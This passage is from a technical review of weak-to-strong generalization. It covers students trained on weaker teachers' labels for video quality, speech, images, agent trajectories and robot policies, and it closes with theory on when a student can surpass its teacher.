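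Cao and colleagues then put the teachers' five scores for each video on a common scale, averaged them, and trained the student to compare two videos at a time. The label for each pair depends on the gap between the two averages and on how much the teachers disagree. Suppose one video averages 66 with a standard deviation of 3 among the teachers, and another averages 60 with a standard deviation of 4. The combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The first video leads by 6, which is between one and two times that uncertainty, so the label is "better". A lead above 10 would make it "superior", and a lead of 5 or less would make the pair "similar".

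With 200,000 videos, the student of the best single teacher had a correlation of 0.591 on unfamiliar material, and combining all five teachers raised it to 0.602. Adding pairs made by deliberately degrading a video, for example by blurring or compressing it to different degrees, raised it much more, to 0.650. Cao and colleagues count the software that does this as another kind of weak teacher. But its labels are reliable, because the more heavily compressed copy of a video nearly always looks worse, so this step doesn't test whether a student can overcome bad supervision.

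They then added a confidence loss and a second round of training, in which the first student served as a teacher. The new pairs were ones that the first student had got wrong or on which it and the original teachers disagreed. The correlation reached 0.722, compared with 0.669 when the second-round pairs were chosen at random and 0.657 when the pairs were difficult but the first student did not relabel them. So the choice of examples accounts for much of the gain, as it did for the chess students that passed their ceiling.

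All of this concerns how a video looks. Quality ratings provide little evidence about whether a weak model could teach a stronger one to recognise actions or follow what happens in a scene.

### Which of these results give a PGR

When an experiment has several versions, the table reports the simplest one. Gains are measured relative to the teacher, in points of accuracy, points of error removed, or correlation.

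| Study and data | Teacher | Student | Metric | Gain | Can PGR be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | small image classifiers | larger ones, random start | accuracy | 3.8 to 6.5 | yes, 48–84%, probably inflated |
| Guo and colleagues, ImageNet and iNaturalist | weaker image classifiers | ViT-B, pretrained without labels | accuracy | 2.0 and 4.2 | yes, 62% and 53%, same caution |
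| Li and colleagues, clipart | five image classifiers | CLIP with a linear probe | accuracy | 0.0 to 10.9 | yes, 1–48% |
| Prakash and colleagues, conversations | three recognisers, majority procedure | smaller recogniser | word error rate | 3.7 | yes, 75%, but the student is not the stronger model |
| *GigaSpeech 3*, Arabic dialects | recogniser trained on little data | recogniser trained on its transcripts | word error rate | about 1 to 5 | no, there is no ceiling |
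| Lin and colleagues, African accents | Whisper Small | Whisper Small | word error rate | unclear | only if one settles which model was the teacher |
| Attia and colleagues, classrooms | human transcribers | wav2vec 2.0 | word error rate | unknown | no, teacher and ceiling scores are missing |
| Cao and colleagues, unfamiliar videos | five quality models | 7-billion-parameter multimodal model | rank correlation | 0.008 to 0.057 | roughly, 29–63% for three teachers |

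The evidence on audio and video is very thin. All of the audio results are for speech recognition, and only one speech PGR in the table can be calculated without guessing about the teacher. The student in that case is smaller than most of its teachers. The video figures come from one study of one subjective task, with a ceiling taken from other videos. These results are equally consistent with weak supervision working as well on audio and video as on text and with it working much worse. The evidence on images is better. With the simplest methods, results range from a student that does worse than its teacher to one that recovers about four fifths of the gap, which overlaps almost completely with the range on text.

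## Agents and robots: learning from a weaker model's actions

A model that chooses actions, which researchers call a policy, partly determines its own future inputs. A robot that knocks over a cup has to deal with a fallen cup at the next step, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next photograph it is given. One early mistake can therefore lead a policy into situations that its training never covered. Most tasks for agents and robots have this problem, though chess puzzles that ask for a single move don't.

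Actions differ from labels in two other ways. First, several actions may be equally good. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. A student that disagrees with the expert at some step may therefore be right, and a student that averages the two routes hits the obstacle. Second, people usually care about whether the whole attempt succeeded, and one bad step can make it fail even if every other step was good.

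### Compounding error

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict a demonstrator's actions from recorded attempts, or trajectories. It is the equivalent of naive fine-tuning for control. Ross and Bagnell proved the classical result about its errors in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives it in this form:

J(teacher) − J(student) ≲ min(H, εH²)

H is the number of steps, and J is the expected total reward over an attempt, with at most one point per step. ε is the probability that the student fails to pick the teacher's action at a given step. The square appears because a student that leaves the teacher's path and never gets back may lose a point at every remaining step. Over H steps, this adds up to an expected loss of about εH²/2. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.1 percent, the student could lose about 5 points out of 100, whereas it would lose only 0.1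 on 100 unconnected predictions with the same error rate.

This is a worst case for a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), the bound is tight in an example with just three states, but many real mistakes can be undone, as when a gripper misses an object and tries again. Quadratic growth also requires a reward at every step. If an attempt earns one point for success and nothing otherwise, the loss is at most εH, which grows in proportion to the length of the task. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a joint, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the loss can grow exponentially with H when the system is unstable, and that longer demonstrations don't help.

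All of these results use the teacher as the standard of good behaviour. They limit how much worse than its teacher a student can perform, but not how much it can improve on a teacher that makes mistakes.

### One student, two scores

The same models can have a much lower PGR per attempt than per step, and the difference grows with the length of the task. Suppose that every step must be right and that errors at different steps are independent. The teacher errs on 2 percent of steps, so it completes 0.98¹⁰⁰ of its 100-step attempts, or about 13 percent. The student errs on 1.25 percent of steps and the ceiling model on 0.5 percent:

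| Score | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 2% | 1.25% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| Success, 10 steps | 81.7% | 88.2% | 95.1% | 0.48 |
| Success, 100 steps | 13.3% | 28.4% | 60.6% | 0.32 |
| Success, 500 steps | 0.004% | 0.19% | 8.2% | 0.02 |

PGR falls because removing the last few errors raises the success rate most. Over 100 steps, cutting the error rate from 2 to 1.25 percent adds 15 points of success, and cutting it again to 0.5 percent adds 32. If one laboratory scored a language model step by step and another scored a robot by whole attempts, PGRs of 0.50 and 0.32 could easily be mistaken for evidence that weak supervision works less well on actions.

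Real errors are not independent, since a robot may recover from a mistake, or one mistake may cause the next. This formula therefore cannot be used to convert one score into the other.

### When closer imitation gives worse control

A policy with lower error per step may not succeed more often. *Tune to Learn* (2026) varied how stiffly a robot's motors follow commands. Policies trained with soft, heavily damped motors predicted the demonstrated actions less accurately than policies trained with stiff ones, yet they succeeded more often, because the soft motors reduced the effect of each wrong command.

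Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found the same separation without changing the motors. They built a simulator in which scripted controllers move blocks and press switches as a human might, with smooth, varied plans and occasional mistakes that they then correct. On two tasks, the clones' success generally held up or kept rising long after their error on held-out demonstrations had begun to grow. The clones were much less successful when that error was lowest than at the end of training. This raises a concern for weak-to-strong experiments, because EleutherAI decided when to stop training its language students by how well they fit held-out weak labels, and that rule would have picked a poor policy on these two tasks.

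Other results in the simulator point the same way. Clones given the last 24 steps as well as the current one fit the demonstrations better but succeeded less often. Rescaling the inputs barely changed the training and validation errors but changed success substantially. Success was more closely related to how far the clone differed from the script in situations that the clone itself had reached.

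The simulator also allows a test of compounding error. Clones that chose a new action at every step almost always failed, even with unlimited data, while clones that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. Compounding error may explain only part of this difference. Committing to 25 actions leaves fewer decisions to get wrong, but a clone that decided at every step from an observation up to nine steps old did nearly as well. Another reason may be that the demonstrator follows a plan that a clone can't infer from the current situation. When Park and Levine made the scripted demonstrator draw up a new plan at every step, the difference between the two kinds of clone shrank but did not disappear.

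These experiments compare clones of a competent demonstrator with one another, so they don't measure whether a student can outperform a weak demonstrator. But they show that a PGR computed from prediction error could be badly misleading for robots.

### Agents that learn from a weaker agent's attempts

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, extended the weak-to-strong design to tasks with many steps. They used three simulated environments:

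- WebShop, where the agent searches an online shop and buys a product that fits a description
- ScienceWorld, where it carries out elementary science experiments, such as testing whether something conducts electricity
- AlfWorld, where it does household chores, such as heating an object and putting it away

The agents are language models that read a description of their surroundings and reply with a written command, such as a search query or an instruction to open a container. The experiment therefore uses actions instead of labels, but both the inputs and the actions are still text.

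In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B teaches Llama-2-13B:

1. The weak model trains on expert demonstrations and then attempts each training task several times, with different sampling settings for variety. The environment gives each attempt a score from 0 to 1 (in AlfWorld, only 0 or 1).
2. The researchers merge all the attempts at a task into a tree. Two attempts share a path as long as they take exactly the same action after similar observations, and they split at the first difference. Successes and failures end up on the same tree.
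3. The strong model learns from the tree in one of two ways. In Tree DPO, it learns to prefer the better-scoring of two continuations that start from the same point. In the other version, a search procedure picks one path per task for it to imitate.

The search is Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through board games. It goes through the tree many times, and at each fork it takes the branch with the highest value of

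total reward / visits + γ √(log N / visits)

where N is the overall number of visits. The first term favours branches that have done well and the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose γ is 1, and after ten visits one branch has an average reward of 0.6 from eight visits and another has 0.5 from two. Their values are about 1.14 and 1.57, so the search tries the second branch next. When it has finished, the procedure walks down the tree, always taking the branch with the best average, and the student imitates that path.

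The search takes no new actions in the environment. Because the tree's branches split and never rejoin, every complete path is essentially one of the weak model's own attempts. The search therefore seems closer to choosing the best attempt using the environment's scores, though Ye and colleagues describe it as combining the best steps.

The table gives average rewards, multiplied by 100, and the PGR calculated from them. The ceiling can be defined in two ways. The usual ceiling is the 13-billion-parameter model trained on expert demonstrations. Ye and colleagues use "ceiling model" to mean that same model after further training to prefer the experts' attempts to its own.

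| | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Student, Tree DPO | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Student, tree search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Expert-trained strong model | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| "Ceiling model" | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| PGR of tree search, expert-trained model as ceiling | 251% | 137% | 190% |
| PGR of tree search, "ceiling model" as ceiling | 88% | 108% | 89% |

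Both students beat their teacher everywhere, and they also beat the expert-trained model. Ye and colleagues report recovering up to 39.4 percent of the ceiling's performance, but calculating the recovery from these scores gives a different figure with either ceiling.

The high PGRs are not comparable with those for naive fine-tuning on text or images, because no run has the student imitate everything the weak model did. The researchers also get correct information from the environment about which attempts succeeded, which is what they measure. A person supervising an agent on a task beyond their own ability would often lack this information.

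It is also unclear whether the student starts from the untrained model or the expert-trained one. Ye and colleagues describe the supervision as purely weak, but in their theory Tree DPO falls back to the expert-trained strong model when the preference pairs carry no information, which would be impossible for a student that had never seen the expert demonstrations. In all twelve comparisons across their models and environments, Tree DPO finished between 0.5 and 4.5 points above the expert-trained version of the same student, even when the teacher was nearly 14 points worse than that version. This would be a strange coincidence if the student had started from the untrained model. If it started from the expert-trained one, the experiment shows that a weak model's scored attempts can improve a strong model that already has good supervision. That is useful, but it doesn't show what a strong model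 can learn from weak supervision alone.

Some of the margins are small. On AlfWorld's 134 test tasks, the teacher succeeded on 60, the expert-trained model on 69, the tree-search student on 77 and the "ceiling model" on 79. The student's lead over the expert-trained model is eight tasks, or 6 points, and the standard error of a single score is about 4 points. Ye and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0001 over five random seeds, but repeating the training doesn't add test tasks. The ScienceWorld result also depends on the size of the tree. With six attempts per task, the student scored 58.2, above the "ceiling model", but with seven it scored 54.9, below it.

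The effect also appears with other models. Qwen2.5-14B, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, reached 76.1 on WebShop after tree search, compared with 71.7 for its expert-trained version and 65.5 for the teacher. Llama-3-8B improved more with a better teacher. Its WebShop score rose from 60.8 to 63.7 with attempts from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and to 65.3 with attempts from the 13-billion-parameter version. Strengthening the penalty that keeps the Tree DPO student close to the weak model lowered its ScienceWorld score from 54.9 to 49.2.

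The paper offers little evidence that the failures in its title matter, because none of its ablations removes them. The closest ablation, on AlfWorld with Llama-3-8B, replaces the tree's pairs with random pairs of whole attempts. This lowers the score from 61.9 to 60.4, compared with 59.7 for the expert-trained model, but both kinds of pair include a worse attempt for the student to avoid. The tree-search student scored 65.7 without training on any failures, and benefits from them only because the search steers around them.

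### What robots gain from imitation alone

Robotics researchers rarely set out to study weak teachers, but some have fine-tuned large pretrained policies on the actions of smaller policies. The large policies are usually vision-language-action models, which build on a model pretrained on images and text.

*RLDG* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the best example of a student beating its teacher. The teachers were small policies, each trained by reinforcement learning on a single task with occasional human help. The students were OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, and Octo, both pretrained on large collections of robot data. The students learned only by imitating recordings of the teachers, without rewards or practice of their own.

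| Test | Teacher | OpenVLA | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar scene | 20/20 | 19/20 | 4/20 |
| Pick and place, new object and background | 1/20 | 10/20 | 4/20 |
| Plugging in four new kinds of connector | 49/80 | 73/80 | 50/80 |

In the familiar scene, the teacher succeeded every time and OpenVLA almost every time. With a new object and background, the teacher almost always failed while OpenVLA succeeded half the time, a difference far too large to be luck even with 20 attempts each. On connectors, the students' data came from three teachers, one for each connector seen in training. The 49 successes are those of the best teacher, so OpenVLA's lead may come partly from having learned from all three. Octo did no better than that teacher on connectors.

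These teachers are weak only outside their own task, and OpenVLA beat them only outside that task. Similarly, Cao and colleagues' student models for video quality beat their teachers only on unfamiliar videos.

Xu and colleagues also separated the effect of the actions in a recording from the effect of the situations in which they occur. In human demonstrations of an insertion task, they replaced each human action with the one the small policy would have chosen. With 25 to 75 demonstrations, this raised the student's success rate by more than 50 percent. Training on recordings of the small policy acting by itself raised it further, but most of the benefit came from the better actions.

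The teacher can also be a program, such as the planner described in *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026), which turns one human demonstration into 1,000 simulated ones for a humanoid robot. Policies trained on the simulated demonstrations succeeded in 89 percent of attempts on average, compared with 48 percent for policies trained on 100 human demonstrations. The planner adds noise to the robot's movements but records the action without the noise, so the student also learns what to do when slightly off course. The policies trained on simulated data had ten times as many demonstrations, and the comparison doesn't show whether they outperformed the planner.

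*Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) comes closer to comparing the student with its teacher. Its policy learned from motion planners in simulation. On 64 real tasks, its success rate was 23 percent higher than that of sampling-based planners and 17 percent higher than that of optimisation-based ones. But the teacher planned in simulation and the tests were in the real world, so the student may have done better partly because it copes better with imperfect information about its surroundings.

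Action labels for training robots can also come from a model that predicts which actions would produce what a video shows. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the use of this approach in the robot model GR00T N1 and warns that it introduces errors into the labels.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the goal of learning from imperfect human demonstrations as learning what the person meant to do, although the data contain only what the person did. *SCAPE* (2021), a paper on robot control, holds that cloning alone cannot improve on the demonstrations. That claim is too strong when the mistakes are random. In the invented example, the teacher errs on 2 percent of steps and completes 13 percent of its attempts. If its errors fall at random, a student that always took the teacher's most frequent action in each situation would complete every attempt. The gain looks enormous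 because the score counts whole attempts, even though the student averages out only small errors. But many modern robot policies draw their actions from a learned distribution instead of taking the most frequent one, so they can reproduce even random errors.

### What rewards, corrections and practice add

A recent robot experiment shows imitation falling short and then adds other kinds of help one at a time. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Patches*, started from π0.5, a large vision-language-action model that handled most of a task but failed at delicate moments, such as fitting a peg into a socket. For each delicate phase they trained a very small network by reinforcement learning, with human interventions. When this specialist took over at the critical moment, the robot succeeded in all 30 test attempts. They then tried to teach the specialist's skill to the large model.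 On a task in which two arms fit a peg into a socket, the results were as follows:

| What the large model learned from | Successes | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|
| The actions in 10 recorded attempts | 18/30 | 11.1 |
| One new action from the specialist for each recorded moment | 20/30 | 9.2 |
| Eight new actions, equally weighted | 23/30 | 7.3 |
| Eight new actions, weighted by a critic | 27/30 | 6.7 |
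| The same, plus 10 attempts of its own | 30/30 | 6.5 |

(Jerkiness is the average rate of change of the arms' acceleration, and the specialist's own figure is 10.3.)

The first three rows show results for imitation alone. Copying the recorded actions gave a 60 percent success rate, and the student picked up the specialist's jitter along with its skill. Showing the student several of the specialist's proposals for the same moment helped, probably because it could then separate what the proposals had in common from the noise. Neighbouring rows differ by only a few attempts, so the overall trend is more reliable than the difference between any two of them.

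The fourth row adds rewards. The critic is a network trained on successes and failures to predict how well an action will turn out. Jiang and colleagues standardise its ratings of the eight proposals and weight each proposal by exp(rating / 0.1). A proposal one standard deviation above average therefore gets about 22,000 times the weight of an average one, so the student mostly learns from the proposal the critic rates highest.

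In the last row, the large student model also practices by acting on its own, while the specialist and critic label the situations it gets into without taking control. This addresses compounding error because the student receives labels for the situations its own mistakes produce. Adding more recordings of the specialist instead helped less. On a table-clearing task, the student succeeded 90 percent of the time after training on 50 recordings, and 100 percent of the time after training on 10 recordings and 10 of its own attempts.

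After training, the student succeeded in every test attempt on six tasks, and its movements were 30 to 67 percent less jerky than the specialists'. The specialists had also succeeded in every attempt, so the student could only match their success rate.

Several other robot students have outperformed the source of their actions, but with similar help. *Refined Policy Distillation* (Jülg, Burgard and Walter, 2025) used reinforcement learning, guided by the teacher's actions, to train policies that surpassed a much larger vision-language-action teacher in simulation. *SCAPE* copies a demonstrated action only if a value estimate rates it above the action the policy would have taken. *RL Token* (2026) describes another method, RECAP, which trains a large robot model on demonstrations, its own attempts and human interventions, with more weight on actions that turned out better than expected. Because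 RECAP trains on all three together, we can't tell from the finished policy how much each one contributed.

Practice may not be enough without a better source of actions. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), small specialist policies trained by reinforcement learning took over where a large policy tended to fail. Recordings of the large policy and the specialists working together made better training data than human demonstrations alone. A large model trained on the original policy's own attempts, each given a reward of 0 or 1, did worse and failed to generalize. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) take it as established that further training after imitation, typically with rewards, has been critical for reaching human or superhuman performance.

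None of these robot studies reports all three scores needed for PGR on the same test. The ceiling is the hardest to supply, because a robot task has no set of correct actions to train on. Human demonstrations are the obvious substitute, but they can be worse than the teacher's. In the familiar pick-and-place scene, OpenVLA succeeded 16 times out of 20 after training on human demonstrations and 19 times after training on recordings of the small policy, its teacher, which succeeded every time. With the human-trained model as the ceiling, PGR would be (19 − 20) / (16 − 20), or 0.25, which is positive even though the student did worse than its teacher.

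## What theory says the student's gain depends on

The experiments on text, images, speech and robots differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of modality. Theory offers another approach, because its formulas show what the student's gain depends on, and modality is not one of the variables. In the main theories, every input, whether a photograph or a sentence, is a list of numbers. A pretrained model turns it into another list of numbers, its features, and training fits a simple function, usually a linear one, to those features. If the kind of data matters, it must act through something the formulas contain, such as the features of the two models, the number of weak labels or the measure of error.

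### Gain and misfit

The simplest result concerns misfit, which is how much the trained student's outputs differ from its teacher's. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its teacher by at least the misfit.

Let w(x) be the teacher's output on input x, s(x) the student's output and g(x) the correct answer, and let E[…] be the average over all inputs. The teacher's error is E[(w − g)²], the student's error is E[(s − g)²] and the misfit is E[(w − s)²]. The proof has four steps.

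1. Let V be the set of all functions that the student could become through training. Assume that V contains the truth g, and that V is convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Linear probes meet the second condition, since averaging the weights of two probes gives another probe. Training picks the member of V closest to the teacher, so s is the projection of w onto V.
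2. Take a small step from the student towards the truth, to s + t(g − s), with t between 0 and 1. By convexity this point is also in V, so it can't be closer to the teacher than s is: E[(w − s)²] ≤ E[(w − s − t(g − s))²].
3. Expand the right-hand side, cancel the common term and divide by t. This leaves 2E[(w − s)(g − s)] ≤ t · E[(g − s)²]. It holds however small t is, so E[(w − s)(g − s)] can't be positive. Geometrically, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees.
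4. Expand the teacher's error in the same way: E[(w − g)²] = E[(w − s)²] + E[(s − g)²] − 2E[(w − s)(g − s)]. Step 3 shows that the last term, with its minus sign, can't be negative. The teacher's error is therefore at least the misfit plus the student's error.

Rearranged, this says:

student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The ceiling model would learn g exactly and have zero error, so PGR, computed from squared errors, is at least 0.05/0.20, or 25 percent. For a linear probe, the student's error is exactly 0.15, because the probe can also move away from the truth without leaving V, which makes the angle exactly 90 degrees.

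A student that copies its teacher perfectly has no misfit and gains nothing. But more misfit does not always mean more gain, since adding random noise to the student's outputs would raise the misfit and make the student worse. The theorem does not cover the noisy student, because it is no longer the closest fit to the teacher.

Misfit can be measured without correct labels, but the teacher's error can't. To choose among students that learned from different teachers, the paper picks the one with the smallest difference between teacher error and misfit. It tests this rule on Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, with eight small teachers and a larger student, MolBERT. The rule picked the best student, but every student's true error was 0.04 to 0.17 above the difference, so the simple inequality failed in all eight cases.

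### When the assumptions fail

Real students rarely meet the assumptions exactly, so the inequality can fail. If the truth lies outside V, at a squared distance ε from its nearest member, the bound has an extra term of order √ε. When ε is 0.01, that term is of order 0.1, which is larger than the misfit in the example, so the theorem may no longer guarantee any gain. Training on n weak labels instead of unlimited data adds terms that shrink only as n^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as much data.

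The theorem assumes nothing about the teacher, so it covers teachers that label unfamiliar images. But on the photographs that Jeon and colleagues corrupted with glass blur, even a probe trained on correct labels was usually wrong. The probes could not come close to representing the correct labelling, so the theorem guaranteed no gain.

Training a whole network also breaks convexity, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their outputs. The proof then no longer applies, though the paper's experiments suggest that the relationship still roughly holds. The proof also doesn't cover accuracy. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) reports that later work by Mulgund and Pabbaraju extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error.

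The most serious failure occurs when the larger model has worse features. In one simulation, a two-layer and an eight-layer network learned their features from artificial tasks. With ten tasks of 2,000 examples each, the eight-layer network learned better features and, as the student, gained about as much as its misfit. With five tasks of 250 examples each, the two-layer network learned better features, and misfit then measured how much the eight-layer student lost by disagreeing with its teacher. The strong model is therefore the one with better features for the data at hand, which may not be the larger model when there is little pretraining material for that kind of data.

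### When the two models use different features

Dong and colleagues trace a large misfit, which the misfit theorem doesn't explain, to differences between the features the two models use. Suppose both models have to identify the make of a car from a photograph. The teacher relies on body shape and the student on the logo. The teacher makes mistakes about shapes because it learned from a few noisy examples. Those mistakes are almost unrelated to the logos, so they act like random errors in the student's training labels and average out over many cars.

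To make this precise, they treat fine-tuning as linear regression on features that vary in only a few directions. The number of directions is the model's intrinsic dimension, d_w for the teacher and d_s for the student. The correlation dimension, d_sw, measures how much the two sets of directions overlap. It is 0 when they are perpendicular and can't exceed the smaller of d_w and d_s. The teacher learns from n correct labels with random noise of variance σ², and the student from N weak labels. The noise then contributes this much to their squared errors:

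teacher: σ² · d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ² · [d_sw + (d_s/N) · (d_w − d_sw)] / (n − d_w − 1)

The student inherits all of the teacher's noise in the directions they share, and adding weak labels doesn't reduce it. In the directions that only the teacher uses, the noise shrinks by a factor of d_s/N.

In their simulations, d_w is 200 and d_s is 100. Suppose the student trains on 1,000 weak labels. With an overlap of 10, its noise error is (10 + 0.1 × 190)/200, or 14.5 percent of the teacher's. With an overlap of 90, it is 50.5 percent. If noise is the only source of error, PGR is at least 85 percent in the first case and at least 49 percent in the second, even though the model sizes and the amount of data are the same.

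Dong and colleagues also tested this on estimating people's ages from 23,708 photographs of faces. The teachers were linear probes on five ResNet image models, and the student was a probe on CLIP. PGR tended to be higher when the overlap was small relative to the teacher's dimension, and when the student's dimension was lower than the teacher's. It fell as the teachers received a larger number of correct labels, and rose when the researchers added random noise to the training ages. A higher PGR therefore sometimes meant only that the teacher had more random error for the student to remove.

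The account applies when both models can represent the task well and the teacher's main problem is too little data or noisy data. When Dong and colleagues made the noise in a simulation as small as the error from imperfect features, the student could fail to beat its teacher. The account is therefore less informative about human supervisors, who may not be able to understand the task at all. It is also hard to reconcile with the results on preference prediction. People often disagree about which reply is better, so the labels are noisy, and on this account alone PGR should be high, but Burns and colleagues got their lowest PGRs on that task. Perhaps their teachers' errors came mostly from poor features, or perhaps teachers and students from one model family shared too many features.

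### Which mistakes the student can reproduce

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* allows for a teacher whose features are inadequate. It follows each of the teacher's mistakes and works out whether the student's features can express it. The main formula gives the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the ceiling model:

gap ≈ ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

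Here y is the list of correct answers to n examples. P_w keeps the part of y that the teacher can express with its principal features, which are those that n examples capture reliably. I − P_w leaves the rest, which the teacher gets wrong. P_s then keeps the part of those mistakes that the student can express with its principal features and therefore learns as if it were true.

In a worked example, the correct answer y is a random number with variance 1. The teacher's one useful feature is √0.6 · y + √0.4 · z, where z is unrelated noise, also with variance 1. The best prediction from that feature is 0.6y + 0.49z, which leaves an error of 0.4y − 0.49z and a mean squared error of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student has a clean feature for y and no useful feature for z, so it learns from the teacher to predict 0.6y. It keeps the teacher's 0.4y error but drops the noise, which lowers the mean squared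 error to 0.16. The same student trained on correct answers would have no error, so PGR is (0.40 − 0.16) / 0.40, or 60 percent.

The misfit theorem gives the same answer, since the misfit on new inputs is 0.24 and 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. On the training inputs, however, the misfit is almost zero, because the student also has a very large number of meaningless features and uses them to memorise the teacher's noise. This memorisation has almost no effect on the student's predictions for new inputs, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. Misfit therefore predicts the gain only when it is measured on inputs that the student did not train on.

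Calculating the gap requires correct labels, but calculating a bound on it requires only the two models' features. The researchers compared this bound with the student's error in three sets of experiments, and the two correlated strongly in all three. In the first set, 150 small transformers taught MolBERT about molecules. In the second, 22 text-embedding models taught a stronger one. In the third, 28 smaller language models taught Qwen-7B, and the whole of Qwen-7B was trained.

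Each set of experiments kept the student fixed, so the results show that features can predict which teacher is better for a given student, but not that features explain differences between tasks. If the models and inputs stay the same and only the question changes, the bound doesn't change, whereas PGR on text depends heavily on the task.

Better features raise the student's ceiling by letting it express more of the truth. They are not always an advantage, though, because P_s may also keep more of the teacher's errors.

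### Examples with an easy and a hard pattern

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look at the composition of the dataset, whereas the accounts so far concern the models. They divide examples into those with only an easy pattern, which both models can use, those with only a hard pattern, which the student alone can use, and those with both patterns.

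A teacher might judge film reviews by words such as "terrible" and miss sarcasm. It would still label a sarcastic review correctly if the review also contained the word "terrible". From many such reviews, the student can learn to recognise sarcasm in reviews with no obvious negative words. Purely sarcastic reviews don't help it learn this, because the teacher's labels for them are close to guesses. Overlap density is the share of examples in the dataset that contain both patterns, here sarcasm and an obvious negative word. If 500 of 10,000 reviews contain both, the overlap density is 5%, and the student has 500 useful examples of sarcasm.

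Real examples aren't marked as easy or hard, so Shin and colleagues estimate the overlap in two steps. They first set aside the examples on which the teacher has low confidence, because these probably contain only the hard pattern. They then look for remaining examples whose features strongly resemble those of the first group, because these probably contain both patterns.

They tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and a linear probe on Llama 3 8B as the student. They also used nine datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark for weak supervision, where a combination of several unreliable label sources serves as the teacher. They varied the share of overlap examples in the student's training data from 0 to 100 percent, and students generally improved as the share rose. On some datasets the student did worse than its teacher, usually because there were few overlap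 examples or the method detected them poorly. On others it roughly matched the teacher, and on the rest it approached the ceiling.

Cleaner labels may explain some of the improvement. The detection method sets aside examples on which the teacher is unsure, so a higher share of overlap examples probably also means fewer wrong labels. A simulation gives better evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers knew which patterns each example contained. The student improved most on examples with only the hard pattern, where the teacher could do no better than guess.

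In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove a similar result for a simple nonlinear model. The student learns easy features from the teacher and gets the hard ones from its own broader pretraining. In Shin and colleagues' account, the student can learn hard features from the weakly labelled data itself if enough examples link them to easy ones. Two collections of the same kind of data, labelled for the same task, could therefore produce very different gains.

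### How bad can the teacher be?

Two theoretical results appear to contradict each other about teachers that barely do better than chance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with a fixed, random first layer, where training adjusts only the output layer. The student has many more units than the teacher. Neither is pretrained, yet the student can do much better than its teacher if its training stops early enough.

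There is a limit to the improvement. Scale the error so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. The student's error then can't fall below the order of the teacher's error squared. Medvedev and colleagues prove this for a much broader class of models, including students with pretrained features. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive a version without unknown constants:

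student error ≥ (teacher error)²

A student's error can't fall below 0.01 if its teacher's error is 0.1, or below 0.81 if its teacher's error is 0.9. If the ceiling model makes no errors, PGR can be at most 1 minus the teacher's error, which is 90 percent for the better teacher and 10 percent for the worse one.

This is because a weak teacher shrinks the signal. If its error is 0.9, its predictions contain about a tenth of the correct answer, mixed with mistakes. Even a student that removed every mistake would predict a tenth of the correct answer, with a squared error of 0.9², or 0.81. The weak labels don't indicate that it should multiply its predictions by ten. The worked example above, where an error of 0.4 became 0.16, reaches this limit exactly.

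Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, find settings in which the teacher's accuracy approaches that of a coin flip and the student's approaches 100 percent. The two analyses make different assumptions:

| | Medvedev and colleagues | Wu and Sahai |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | squared error | share of wrong classifications |
| Why the teacher is weak | too few features | few correct labels, and features that emphasise the signal less |
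| Student's advantage | many more features | features that emphasise the signal more |
| Student's training | stops early | continues until it fits every weak label |
| Weak labels | unlimited | many more than the teacher's correct labels |

The measure of error is enough to remove the contradiction. A classifier needs only the sign of its output to be right. A student that predicts a tenth of the correct value has a squared error of 0.81, but it puts every example in the right class. In Wu and Sahai's model, the student's accuracy is

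1/2 + arctan(signal/noise) / π

The student's accuracy depends only on the ratio of signal to noise in its output, so shrinking both by the same factor has no effect. Accuracy is 53 percent at a ratio of 0.1, 75 percent at a ratio of 1 and 97 percent at a ratio of 10.

More weak labels raise the ratio until it passes a threshold. In one setting that meets the theorem's conditions, a teacher trained on n correct labels does little better than guess, and so would the strong model if it trained directly on those same labels. The strong model succeeds once it has more than about n^1.5 weak labels, or roughly 32,000 if n is 1,000. (The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so the figure gives only a rough idea of scale.)

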